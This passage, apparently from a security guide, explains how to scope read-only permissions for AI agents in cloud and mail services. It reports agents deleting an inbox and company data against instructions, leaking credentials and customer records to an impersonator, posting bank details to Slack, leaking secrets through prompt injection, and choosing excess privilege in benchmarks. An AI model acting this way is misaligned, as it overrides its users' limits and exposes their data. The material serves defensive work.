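| Google Cloud Browser | Projects, folders and the organisation | Access policies only | No | No |
| Google Cloud Storage Object Viewer | Files, but not buckets | No | Files | No |
| Kubernetes view | Most objects in a namespace | Yes | Logs | No |

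None of these roles grants access to the provider's secret store. The biggest difference between them is in access to stored content, which an approver who asks only about secrets would miss.

### What it costs to separate data from settings

Because Azure separates permission to view resources from permission to read the data in them, Reader grants less, but administrators have to assign more roles. Suppose a company keeps 3,000 contracts in one Azure container and wants a weekly report on which resources exist. An agent with Reader can write most of this report but can't open the contracts. To also check when each contract expires, the agent needs Storage Blob Data Reader on the container. If it must also sign in to a payment service, it needs Key Vault Secrets User on one secret. That makes three assignments, and a company with 20 such agents would have 60 to track.

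In Google Cloud, with default bucket settings, the Viewer role alone gives an agent enough access for both the report and the contracts. This suits an agent that does both jobs, but it also lets an agent that only writes the report read all 3,000 contracts.

Azure's default is probably better for agents, because somebody has to decide which data an agent may read before it can read any. But an administrator who is tired of making assignments may assign Storage Blob Data Reader once, over the whole subscription. The agent can then read every container in the subscription, including any created later, and the separation no longer protects the files. If several agents do the same job, the administrator can instead assign the narrow roles to a group that contains them. With all 20 agents in one group, the company would be back to three assignments, and each agent could still read only the one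 container and the one secret.

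## Checking whether reading gives the power to act

An agent with read-only access to a mailbox may find the password to a payment system there and be able to make payments with it. An approver can check for this kind of risk with four questions:

1. Does the content within the agent's reach hold credentials, such as passwords or keys?
2. Do any of the calls that the grant allows return credentials?
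3. Does the mailbox receive reset links or login codes for other accounts?
4. Does the agent also hold a way to send what it reads?

If the answer to question 1, 2 or 3 is yes, the agent may be able to change things elsewhere despite its read-only grant. If the answer to question 4 is yes, it can leak what it reads.

The footprint $A(F)$ counts only the operations that the grant itself allows. To include what the agent could do with credentials it obtains, write $C$ for the set of those credentials and $P(c)$ for the operations that credential $c$ permits:

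$$A^{+}(F) = A(F) \cup \bigcup_{c \in C} P(c)$$

$A(F)$ may contain only reads while $A^{+}(F)$ includes payments and deletions. $C$ can also grow, because one password may open a system that holds other passwords.

### What a read-only credential prevents

Read-only access prevents some serious accidents. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told her agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox anyway. She had to switch off her computer to stop it, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*. If the agent had only had gmail.readonly, it could still have ignored her instruction, but Google's servers would have refused the deletions.

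ICAEW also reports that an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted a company's data while the founder watched. Afterwards, the agent quoted its rule against destructive commands and said it had broken it. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletion, provided the agent had no other credential to use.

A read-only mail credential also stops an agent from altering drafts or sending messages as the user. If someone misuses the agent to take over another account, the agent can't delete the security alert from that account's provider, so the user may notice. These are good reasons to choose read-only access whenever the task allows it. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, a security researcher similarly advises that an agent that only needs to read code shouldn't have write access to the servers that run it.

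A read-only limit applies only to the credential that carries it. A mail service can refuse a deletion requested with a read-only token, but it cannot stop the agent from making a payment with a password found in one of the messages.

### Credentials in the content

People email each other passwords and paste keys into support requests. Code repositories and cloud settings often contain these credentials too, as GitGuardian's counts and the Lambda example showed.

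Attackers look for these credentials. Drift is a sales tool owned by Salesloft, and many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In 2025 attackers obtained refresh tokens for these connections and used them to enter the Salesforce systems of more than 700 organisations, according to an article in The Hacker News. They exported data and searched it for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. The refresh tokens were valid, so the attackers did not have to log in or pass a second login check.

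The attackers did the harm in this case by copying records and searching them, which required only read access. The tokens may also have allowed writing.

Material Security, which sells software for monitoring OAuth connections, contributed the article. It doesn't report how many working keys the attackers found or what they did with them. Its explanation that they probably got the tokens through phishing is a guess. The case is still good evidence that attackers consider customer records a likely place to find keys.

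A mailbox's owner can often get a first answer to question 1 within an hour by searching for "password", "API key" and "AKIA", the letters that begin many AWS key identifiers. A secret scanner can do the same for a repository. If she finds a working key, she should revoke it, not just delete the message. A search can miss a password in a screenshot, so finding nothing doesn't prove that the mailbox contains no passwords or keys.

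The answer depends heavily on reach. Suppose that one message in 10,000 contains a working credential, a rate invented for illustration. If messages are independent, the chance that an agent with access to $n$ messages can read at least one credential is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

This is about 98% for the bookkeeper's 40,000 messages and about 0.12% for her 12 invoices. Real messages aren't independent, since passwords tend to cluster in a few conversations, but the difference would remain large under most realistic assumptions.

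### Calls that return credentials

Some calls issue credentials, so an agent may obtain one even if nobody has left a password lying around. AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy includes four actions whose names suggest this. What they return, and what else the caller needs, varies a good deal:

| Action | What it returns | What else the caller needs | Result with ReadOnlyAccess alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| cognito-identity:GetCredentialsForIdentity | Temporary AWS credentials for a user of an app | The user's identity ID and, if the user signs in, proof of login | Can work, but doesn't depend on the policy |
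| codeartifact:GetAuthorizationToken | A token for a store of software packages | The permission sts:GetServiceBearerToken | Fails |
| connect:GetFederationToken | Access and refresh tokens and a sign-in address | A user in Amazon Connect who matches the caller's own credentials | Normally fails for an agent's role |
| lightsail:GetBucketAccessKeys | The IDs of access keys, without their secrets | The bucket's name | Works, but the IDs are not enough to get in |

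Cognito is Amazon's service for giving an app's users limited access to AWS, for example so that a phone app can upload photos. AWS documents *GetCredentialsForIdentity* as a call that returns credentials for a given identity ID and checks any login tokens supplied with it. AWS also says that anyone can make this call without AWS credentials, so removing it from the agent's policy would probably have no effect.

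Other entries in the policy matter more here, such as `cognito-identity:List*`, which lets an agent find identity IDs. If the app accepts guests, a guest's ID is enough to get credentials. AWS's *Getting credentials* calls these "temporary, limited-privilege credentials", but the company running the app sets the limits. If it lets guests upload files, an agent with a guest's credentials can upload them too.

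AWS also includes GetOpenIdTokenForDeveloperIdentity in the ReadOnlyAccess policy. Apps whose own server signs users in use this action to get the token that Cognito accepts as proof of login. At a company with such an app, an agent with ReadOnlyAccess may therefore be able to get the credentials of a signed-in user. The company should deny the agent this action.

CodeArtifact, which stores software packages, requires two permissions before it issues a token. AWS's *GetAuthorizationToken* lists them as codeartifact:GetAuthorizationToken and sts:GetServiceBearerToken. Version 185 of ReadOnlyAccess contains only the first, so an agent with only that policy gets an error instead of a token.

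If another policy supplies the missing permission, the agent can get a token that lasts up to 12 hours, even if the agent's session ends after 15 minutes. AWS's *Service bearer tokens* says the token doesn't work in other services or regions, which limits the damage somewhat. If the agent's CodeArtifact permissions all come from ReadOnlyAccess, the token should allow it to download packages but not publish them.

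Amazon Connect is software for call centres. AWS's *GetFederationToken* explains that the call returns tokens only for the Connect user who corresponds to the caller's own AWS credentials. If there is no such user, Connect returns an error, which is what an agent with its own role should normally get. But if a call-centre manager runs the agent under her own credentials, the agent can sign in to Connect as her and make any change she could make there.

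The Lightsail action is the least dangerous, although it sounds the most dangerous. Lightsail is Amazon's simplified hosting service, and AWS's *AccessKey* states that a bucket's access key gives full access to the bucket and its files. But AWS's *GetBucketAccessKeys* explains that the action returns only the key's ID, which is like a user name without the password. AWS shows the secret only once, when someone creates the key, and the Lightsail entries in ReadOnlyAccess don't include permission to create one. They also omit GetRelationalDatabaseMasterUserPassword, which returns a database password, so AWS seems to have chosen these entries with some care.

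An ordinary agent role therefore gains little from any of the four actions. The Parameter Store entry, ssm:Get*, is a bigger concern, although its name has no reference to credentials.

An approver should check the provider's API reference to see whether a call's response includes fields such as "token", "password" or "secret". If it does, she should find out whose authority the credential carries. A token with the agent's own permissions adds little, while one for another user or role may add a lot. She should also check what else is needed to use the credential and whether the agent has it.

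### Reset links and login codes

Many online services treat access to a mailbox as proof of identity. When a user forgets her password, the service sends a link to her registered address, and whoever opens the link can choose a new password. Some services email a sign-in link or code each time instead of using passwords.

A person who steals an agent's mail token can ask a service for a password reset link and read it as soon as it arrives. The agent could do the same if it had a way to request the reset and open the link, such as a web browser. In either case, read permission for the mailbox can lead to write access to accounts that have no other connection with the agent, such as those that control the company's cloud services or domain name.

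The risk of granting read access to a mailbox depends mainly on which accounts use the address for login or recovery, since old reset links in the archive have usually expired. A new, empty mailbox can be more dangerous than one with ten years of newsletters. The owner can find many of the linked accounts by searching for phrases like "reset your password" and "verification code", then add any important ones she remembers.

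A second login check helps if it doesn't go through the same mailbox. A reset link is usually not enough to get into an account that also requires a hardware key or an authenticator app. A code sent by email gives no protection because the agent can read it too.

Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* describes breaches in 2026 at Vercel, a web-hosting company, and Composio, which connects agents to other software, as examples of the same sequence:

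1. The attackers started with a stolen OAuth token.
2. They used it to read data in Gmail and Drive.
3. They took over email accounts.
4. They moved on to other systems with credentials stored in Drive and with reset or sign-in links from the mail.

By this account, the attackers did the harm at both companies by reading. The documents and links gave them the access they wanted, so they didn't need to send a message from anyone's mailbox.

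The article's author works for Material Security, whose products address each stage of the sequence. The article also describes the two breaches together and doesn't make clear which steps happened at which company. It supports the general point that attackers can get from a mailbox to other accounts, but is weak evidence for how far they got at Vercel or Composio.

### Ways to send what the agent reads

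Reading and sending cause more trouble together than either does alone. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis tested this with a mail agent. It built the agent on OpenClaw, the program Yue had used, and connected it to a Gmail inbox full of realistic but made-up business data. The agent could search the mailbox and send replies. Varonis ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, under general instructions or strict ones that told it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

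In one scenario, someone writing from an outside Gmail address claimed to be "Dan", the team lead, and asked for access to a test system during an emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back AWS keys, database connection details and server login credentials. In another, the sender casually asked for the week's customer export because he was working from home. The agent sent a file listing 247 business customers with their contact details, contract dates and monthly revenue, which totaled about $1.28 million. The agent failed both tests under both sets of instructions.

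The agent did better against more technical tricks. When a malicious application requested access to the Google account, the agent examined where the request would have sent it and stopped before approving it. It also recognised a fake gift-card page, though under the general instructions it first opened the page and typed in invented login details. Varonis concludes that the agent was good at spotting suspicious links but poor at questioning whether a colleague was who he claimed to be.

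In the two failed scenarios, the agent needed read access to get the credentials and the customer list, and permission to send mail to leak them in its replies. A read-only mail grant would therefore have prevented both leaks, unless the agent had another way to send data.

Varonis, which sells data-security software, doesn't report how often it repeated each scenario, so the test can't show how often such an agent would fail. But the failure happened without hidden text or any bug in the mail service. The strict instructions didn't prevent it, much as Yue's instruction didn't save her inbox. Varonis recommends, among other measures, requiring a person's approval before the agent writes to a new address. This would probably have stopped both leaks if the person had checked who was asking.

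An approver also has to consider other agents. Shane Mac, the head of a startup, gave an agent called "Personal CFO" read-only access to his bank accounts. Another of his agents, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's workplace chat on Slack. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that his account balances, building costs and regular bills appeared in a company Slack channel in 2026.

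The finance agent had no access to Slack. According to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, the two agents could exchange messages, and other executives could see the post for about two hours. In Mint, Mac blames an ambiguous instruction and says the agent confused chat groups with similar names, but Heute quotes him as saying nobody had asked for the post.

Here too, sending caused the harm. The bank permission kept money from moving, as intended. An approver who asked question 4 about the finance agent alone would have answered no. Approvers should treat agents that can exchange messages as one agent with all their permissions combined, because anything one of them reads may leave through another.

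The case also shows that a leak can be harmful even if it contains no credentials. When OpenAI introduced a way to connect bank accounts to ChatGPT, Ridhi Shetty, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Cyber Daily that the information the feature collects can reveal "deeply personal details" even if the feature can't change an account.

Data can leave a system through features that don't look like permissions to send anything. In 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that an outsider's instructions could make Slack's AI assistant put a secret from a private channel into a link (TechRadar, *Slack AI could be tricked into leaking login details and more*). If a user clicked the link, her browser sent the secret to the attacker's website. The assistant only had to read messages and write an answer. Slack (2024) patched the flaw and said it had no evidence of unauthorised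 access to customer data.

An approver answering question 4 should therefore check more than mail and chat tools. A tool that opens web pages can send data in the address it requests, and a tool that runs code can usually send data if it has a network connection. An agent can also leak data by editing a document that outsiders can read or, as in the Invariant Labs demonstration, by writing to a public repository.

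### The invoice agent and the four questions

In another invented example, the bookkeeper wants to give her invoice agent gmail.readonly and a tool that opens web pages, so that it can download invoices from suppliers' websites. She has searched her mailbox and found two working passwords. Her accounting software sends its password reset links to the same address.

| Question | Answer | What she can change |
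|---|---|---|
| Does the content hold credentials? | Yes, two working passwords | Change both passwords |
| Do any permitted calls return credentials? | Not beyond those in her messages | Nothing |
| Does the mailbox receive reset links or codes? | Yes, for the accounting software | Register the software to another address that the agent can't read |
| Can the agent send what it reads? | Yes, through the web tool | Limit the tool to the suppliers' websites, or remove it |

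Before these changes, a malicious email might have led the agent to open the accounting software's password reset page, read the reset link in the mailbox and choose a new password. The agent could then have changed the bank details on her outgoing invoices, although nobody had given it any write permission.

The changes close that route. If she limits the web tool instead of removing it, the agent could still enter her data into a form on a supplier's site, so removing the tool is safer if she can download the few remaining invoices herself. She should also repeat the check when she registers for a new service with this address, because one new account can change the answer to question 3 back to yes.

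## Choosing the smallest read grant that is enough

An approver who knows what each permission allows can usually find the smallest suitable grant in four steps. Sometimes two or more grants remain, each allowing something that the others don't, and somebody has to decide which risk matters more.

### The procedure

1. Write the task as a set of operations, $T$, such as "search the mailbox" and "open a message".
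2. List the grants that cover the whole task. A grant $F$ is sufficient if $T \subseteq A(F)$, where $A(F)$ is its footprint, the set of operations it allows.
3. Discard every grant whose footprint strictly contains the footprint of another grant on the list. The ones left are the minimal sufficient grants.
4. If more than one is left, compare what they expose and what they can change.

The bookkeeper's invoice agent has to search her mailbox, open messages and download attachments. Two Gmail scopes that cover this are gmail.readonly and the full-access scope https://mail.google.com/. The gmail.metadata scope is not a candidate because it allows neither searches nor attachment downloads. Step 3 removes the full-access scope because it allows everything gmail.readonly does, plus sending and deleting. Only gmail.readonly is left, so there is nothing to compare in step 4.

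The result depends heavily on how someone writes $T$. If the bookkeeper finds and opens each invoice herself, the agent no longer needs to search, and the much smaller add-on scope for the current message is enough. Before comparing permissions, an approver should ask which operation requires the wide grant and whether a person could do it instead.

For step 2, Google lists the scopes that authorise each method, and any one of them is enough. Xu found that 46% of the methods that need a scope accept more than one, and one method accepts 73. The approver picks a scope for each operation in $T$, then drops any scope she can remove without losing an operation. She can do this by hand for three or four operations, but a longer task needs a small program.

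### Two grants for reading BigQuery metadata

Suppose an agent has to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery. Xu found two minimal sufficient grants for this task, each consisting of a single scope:

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Methods it authorises | 286 | 565 |
| Google services it covers | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something, by Xu's count | 144 | 61 |
| Remaining methods | 142 | 504 |

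The last row is the first row minus the third. Neither grant's footprint contains the other's, so step 3 can't remove either grant.

Neither grant fits the task well, because bigquery lets the agent change data it only needs to read, and cloud-platform.read-only lets it read from many services unrelated to BigQuery. Google evidently has no scope for this task that covers only reads in BigQuery. If it did, step 3 would have removed bigquery, because the read-only scope would have a smaller footprint.

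A company that mainly fears leaks should probably choose bigquery, which authorises far fewer reads, while one that fears damage to its tables should probably choose cloud-platform.read-only. If the company runs the agent under an account that has no permission to change anything in BigQuery, the 144 methods matter much less, and bigquery looks like the better choice for limiting both leaks and damage.

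Some incomparable pairs are easy to choose between. An agent can list the accounts in Google Analytics with either analytics.readonly, which covers 73 methods in 3 services, or analytics.edit, which covers 148 methods in 2 services. Neither scope contains the other, but few approvers would grant editing rights for a reading job just to reduce the number of services by one.

### How often more than one grant remains

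Xu used tables published by Microsoft and Google to find out how common such cases are. Microsoft's has 22,305 entries linking Microsoft Graph permissions to operations, and Google's covers 23,852 methods.

Xu had no records of what real agents do, so the tasks came from the structure of the tables. A typical Google task was all the methods for one type of object, and a typical Graph task was a group of operations with similar web addresses. For each task, a program listed every minimal sufficient grant.

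| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Share with more than one minimal grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, delegated permissions, work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application permissions | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated permissions, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, one type of object | 2,822 | 3.2% |

The 33.3% is only 8 tasks out of 24. Xu attributes Google's much lower rate to its finer scopes for individual services.

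Minimal grants for the same task can differ widely in how many operations they allow. An application can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel with one minimal grant that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265. In the median case for delegated permissions on work accounts, the widest minimal grant allowed 3.6 times as many operations as the narrowest.

Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4 by how much privilege it gives, but this scale is too coarse to help much in choosing the smallest sufficient grant. An application can list and create OAuth permission grants with either Directory.ReadWrite.All, which covers 355 operations, or DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which covers 11. Microsoft rates both 4. In the two larger Graph groups, the ratings were equal for 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs in which neither grant contained the other. They were also equal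 for about 61% of the pairs in which one grant contained the other. An approver therefore has to compare the lists of operations.

The percentages describe Microsoft's and Google's tables and may be quite different for the tasks companies give to agents. Many of the generated tasks also include writing, and Xu gives no separate rate for read-only tasks. The paper is a single-author preprint, though anyone can repeat the counts from the public tables.

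### Where counting operations goes wrong for reading

Because footprints leave out the objects behind the operations, step 3 can even discard the safer grant.

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) compared the methods that Google Calendar's scopes authorise to work out which scopes contain which others. The scope calendar.events.owned.readonly authorises more methods than calendar.events.readonly, so its footprint contains the latter's. Yet its name suggests that it is narrower, and it covers only events that belong to the user. An approver who followed step 3 to the letter would choose calendar.events.readonly instead, which would let the agent read events on other people's calendars too.

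Under the same comparison, calendar.events.owned.readonly and calendar.events.public.readonly are equivalent because they authorise exactly the same methods. But only the first lets an app read the private appointments on a person's own calendar.

Method lists also leave out which parts of an object a method returns. An application with gmail.metadata can call the method for opening a message, but it gets only the headers. If the approver had described the invoice task as "list messages, open a message", gmail.metadata would have looked sufficient, but the agent would have failed on the first invoice because it needed more than the headers.

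Two changes to the procedure fix most of this. In step 1, the approver should note which objects the agent needs and which parts of them, for example "open messages from this supplier, with attachments". In step 3, she should discard a grant with a larger footprint unless its reach is narrower. A system like PAuth, by Sharma and colleagues, goes further by tying permission to the specific objects in a task.

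### Comparing the grants that remain

For step 4, Xu scores each grant on four measures:

- how many operations it allows
- how many of those change something
- how many services it covers
- whether it includes any administrative functions

These measures often rank two grants in opposite orders, as with the BigQuery scopes. At least two measures conflicted this way for 28.7% of the incomparable Google pairs, and the figures for the two larger Graph groups were 23.4% and 15.7%. A single risk score would hide these conflicts, so the approver should see the measures separately. For a read grant, she should also consider how many objects the agent can reach and whether it gets their content, which will often matter most.

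Xu also tested whether language models could make the choice. Xu gave six models from different companies 285 Graph tasks, each with a list of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger than necessary, and told them to choose the grant that gave the least additional authority.

The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the one with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. The other choices weren't necessarily wrong, since a grant with more operations may allow fewer changes. But in 22.1% of decisions, another grant on the list was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. In those cases, the approver could choose a better grant without deciding which risk matters most.

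In a separate test, the models chose only among minimal grants. Given only the permission names, they chose the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. When Xu added each grant's operation count, this rose to 79.9%. Three models then chose that grant almost every time, while the other three did so in 53.1% to 76.5% of cases.

Anyone who asks a model to suggest a grant should therefore give it the counts as well as the names, and still check the answer. The test was also easier than the real job, because the models chose from a finished list. An agent that writes its own request can leave out a permission it needs or ask for one that doesn't exist.

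### How MiniScope computes a grant

MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, automates most of the procedure. It stands between the agent and services such as Gmail or Slack, and keeps the user's credentials so that the agent never holds them. A request goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits a plan, which is a list of the calls it wants to make.
2. MiniScope looks up the scopes that authorise each call and computes the cheapest set that covers them all.
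3. If the set includes a scope that the user hasn't granted yet, MiniScope asks her. She can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse.
4. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and forwards it only if they cover it.

The second step is an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Let $x_v$ be 1 if the solution includes scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $S_e$ be the set of scopes that authorise call $e$. MiniScope then solves

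$$\min \sum_{v} \text{cost}(v)\, x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in S_e} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } e$$

The constraint requires each call to have at least one chosen scope that authorises it. A scope's weight is the number of methods it authorises, though a developer can use a different weight.

By this measure, MiniScope would choose bigquery in the BigQuery case, because 286 is less than 565. The user would see only that scope and wouldn't learn that a read-only alternative existed. Xu reasonably suggests that such systems should show the alternatives to the person who approves the grant.

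Adding up the number of methods in each scope also counts shared methods twice. Suppose a task needs two scopes that allow 10 methods each and share 9 of them. Together they allow 11 methods, but the sum is 20. If a broader scope contains both and allows 15 methods, MiniScope would choose it because 15 is less than 20, even though the narrower pair was enough. Counting each method only once across the combined scopes would avoid this.

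MiniScope also can't control what the agent does within a scope. If a malicious email contains instructions to delete messages, an agent with gmail.readonly needs a new permission, which the user can refuse. If the instructions are only to read other messages, MiniScope allows the calls, as the mail service would.

### What the ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested

Zhu and colleagues also used their solver to check the connectors of ChatGPT and Claude. They compared the permissions each connector requested with the smallest set that would support its advertised actions, and found six connectors that requested more than they needed.

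| Connector | Methods allowed by the requested permissions | Methods allowed by MiniScope's set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were advertised as read-only, but they requested permission to change and delete mail and events. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested only the permissions they needed, and the extra scope for its Drive connector was optional.

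These findings date from December 2025, and both companies may have changed their connectors since. They still show that "read-only" in a product description can describe only the actions the product offers, while its token allows much more. Even MiniScope's set for Gmail allows 32 methods on the whole mailbox.

Zhu and colleagues then asked five language models to choose scopes for invented requests to ten services. The commercial models, such as GPT-5, found MiniScope's answer or one rated equally narrow in 70% to 83% of cases, and the open models did so in 20% to 34%. Some of the errors may have been reasonable choices between incomparable grants, because the study counted any sufficient set with a worse rating as too broad. This probably explains fewer of the open models' errors, since many of their answers didn't cover the task.

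### Agents that take more privilege than they need

Some companies give an agent both narrow and broad tools and trust it to use the narrow ones. Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest this is unwise.

In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. In the first of two tests, each model received a request and short descriptions of 20 skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of work. The model had to choose one skill, though several could often do the job. The researchers had ranked the skills by privilege, from pure observation to administrative control, but they didn't show the models the ranks or tell them to use as little privilege as possible.

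The models failed between 35.5% and 52.7% of the time, nearly always by choosing a skill with more privilege than the request needed. The failure rate depended heavily on the wording of the request, ranging from 3.3% to 16.7% when the wording made the necessary authority fairly clear and from 75.3% to 87.3% when it hinted at a broader job than the user needed. A user who writes "find this month's invoices from Acme" instead of "sort out my supplier mail" may therefore get an agent that is more useful and uses less privilege.

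In the second test, each model received a skill and had to choose tools that stayed within it. Failure rates were higher still, from 45.2% to 66.6%, but they are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues counted any tool outside the smallest set as excess privilege. An unnecessary read tool could therefore count the same as an administrator's tool.

The other benchmark, ToolPrivBench, tests what happens when a low-privilege tool fails. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job alone. The low-privilege tools returned temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors.

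Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while a narrow one was still available. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. In the 99 scenarios where the broad tools exposed more data than necessary, rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

The results for GPT-5.2 are probably the most useful to an approver. The model chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. A short demonstration in which every tool works would miss most of these cases. When an agent asks for a wider permission after an error, the approver should check the error message first. If the error was a lost connection, the agent should try again with the permission it has.

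Yang and colleagues found that telling models to prefer narrow tools reduced the problem, though less so once tools began to fail. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a similar instruction lowered the rate for a model without special training only from 45.2% to 41.2% of scenarios. Special training worked better, bringing Qwen3-8B down to 27.0%.

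General safety training may not reduce agents' use of excessive privilege. Yang and colleagues tried a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It made one model much safer by the usual measure, but that model's use of excessive privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so we wouldn't expect training agents to refuse harmful ones to help.

These results are compatible with the 99.0% in Xu's test, because Xu told the models to choose the least authority and gave them a list of grants to compare. In the two benchmarks, the models were trying to complete a task, and by default nobody mentioned privilege. Models seem to be quite good at recognising a smaller grant when asked, but much less reliable at looking for one on their own. The approver should therefore choose the grant before the agent starts work and leave out the broader tools.

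### What Microsoft 365 apps request

An approver may also want to know whether a vendor's request is normal. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) found more than 8,000 third-party applications for Microsoft 365 but could get both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 of them.

The most common requests were for limited access. User.Read, which lets an application read the signed-in user's profile, appeared in 48% of the applications. The sign-in permissions openid and profile appeared in 37% and 36%. Applications requested between 1 and 32 permissions each.

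Longo and colleagues then sorted the applications into 24 groups by purpose, such as file management or e-learning, and looked for unusual requests within each group. Three statistical methods all flagged the same 139 applications, or 13%. One was Seismic for Outlook, a sales tool with the application permission Directory.Read.All, which lets it read the company's entire directory. The researchers saw nothing in its description that justified this. They also questioned why monday.com, which makes project management software, asked for permission to read and change how every user in the organisation signs in.

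The researchers examined eight flagged applications by hand. They say six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions of the individual applications support this for only four. They judged only the permissions requested and did not observe how the applications used them.

Comparison with similar products can also mislead. Two of the eight, Brochesia and Vizerto, stood out because they used permissions limited to a particular team or chat, which are rare but are what an approver should want. HubSpot and Applauz asked to read Teams conversations, although their descriptions presented them as notification tools. They looked normal because many other notification tools ask for the same thing.

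A tool may therefore request more access than its task needs, even if competing tools request the same access. An approver could ask the tool's makers which notification requires the text of a conversation and, if they can't name one, try the tool without that permission.

An application's permissions may not be listed before it is installed. When Longo and colleagues installed the Wikipedia application through Word, Teams and Microsoft's Marketplace, only Teams gave any information about its permissions beforehand. An administrator can first install an application in a separate test organisation and read the granted permissions in Entra. The researchers obtained many of their permission lists this way.

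## Narrowing a read grant further and checking its use

The smallest grant that covers a task may still be far too wide. The bookkeeper's agent needs 12 invoices, but the narrowest Gmail scope that lets the agent find them without help gives it access to 40,000 messages. An approver can sometimes reduce this access with a setting or a few lines of policy. Otherwise she has to put another program between the agent and the data, which takes more work and requires her to trust that program too.

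### Limits by resource and condition

The easiest limits to apply are the ones the provider already offers. Google's drive.file, Microsoft's Sites.Selected and GitHub's fine-grained tokens all restrict an agent to named objects, and a cloud policy can limit access to a particular bucket and prefix and set an end date. A policy can also require that requests come from a particular network address. This stops a thief from using a stolen credential on another computer, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent, whose requests still come from the right address.

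If the provider has no suitable limit, the owner can often move the data instead. The bookkeeper could open a second mailbox for invoices, ask the supplier to write to it, and forward this year's 12 invoices there by hand. An agent with gmail.readonly on that mailbox can search all of it and will find only invoices. It also won't see password reset links, as long as she never registers the new address with another service. This takes perhaps an hour, and for a small business it is probably the best option in this section.

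### AWS session policies

An AWS role often serves several tasks, so its permissions are wider than any one of them requires. A session policy narrows the role for a single run. A program takes on the role through an operation called AssumeRole, sends a policy along with the request, and gets back temporary credentials. As AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains, these credentials allow only what the role's own policy and the session policy both allow:

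$$P_{\text{session}} = P_{\text{role}} \cap P_{\text{policy}}$$

A carelessly written AWS session policy can't give an agent more access than the role has. By contrast, an application gets whatever access either Exchange or Entra allows.

Suppose a role called agent-files has ReadOnlyAccess, and today's task concerns only the invoices from October. The administrator saves this session policy as october.json:

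```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-invoices",
      "Condition": {"StringLike": {"s3:prefix": "2026/10/*"}}
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-invoices/2026/10/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the agent list the files whose names begin with "2026/10/", and the second lets it fetch them. This command starts a session that lasts 15 minutes:

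```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-files \
  --role-session-name october-invoices \
  --duration-seconds 900 \
  --policy file://october.json
```

With the resulting credentials, the agent can't read September's invoices, scan a DynamoDB table or look up a function's environment variables, although the role can do all three. Adding s3:DeleteObject to the session policy wouldn't let the agent delete files, because ReadOnlyAccess doesn't include that permission. If the files are encrypted with a customer-managed key, both the session policy and the role normally have to include kms:Decrypt.

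A separate program, rather than the agent, should run this command and give the agent only the temporary credentials. If the agent holds credentials that let it assume the role, it can do so again without the session policy.

AWS notes that a policy attached to a resource, such as a bucket, can sometimes allow a request that the session policy doesn't mention, depending on whom the bucket's policy names. An explicit denial in the session policy blocks the request.

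AWS limits a session policy to 2,048 characters. This is enough to list a few dozen file names but not several hundred, so it helps to store files under prefixes that match the tasks. Google Cloud has a similar mechanism for its file storage, called a Credential Access Boundary.

### Rich Authorization Requests

An OAuth scope is just a name, with no place for a sender or a date. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023 as RFC 9396, let an application describe the access it wants in more detail. The application sends a parameter called authorization_details, which for the invoice task might look like this:

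```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "mail_read",
    "actions": ["search", "read"],
    "datatypes": ["body", "attachments"],
    "sender": "billing@supplier.example",
    "received_after": "2026-01-01"
  }
]
```

The standard requires only the type field and defines a few common optional fields, including actions and datatypes. The owner of each service defines the permitted types and any further fields, so mail_read, sender and received_after are made-up examples. The authorization server can show these details on the consent screen and tie them to the token. The mail service then has to check every request against them. With such a token, the agent could search for and open only the supplier's 12 messages.

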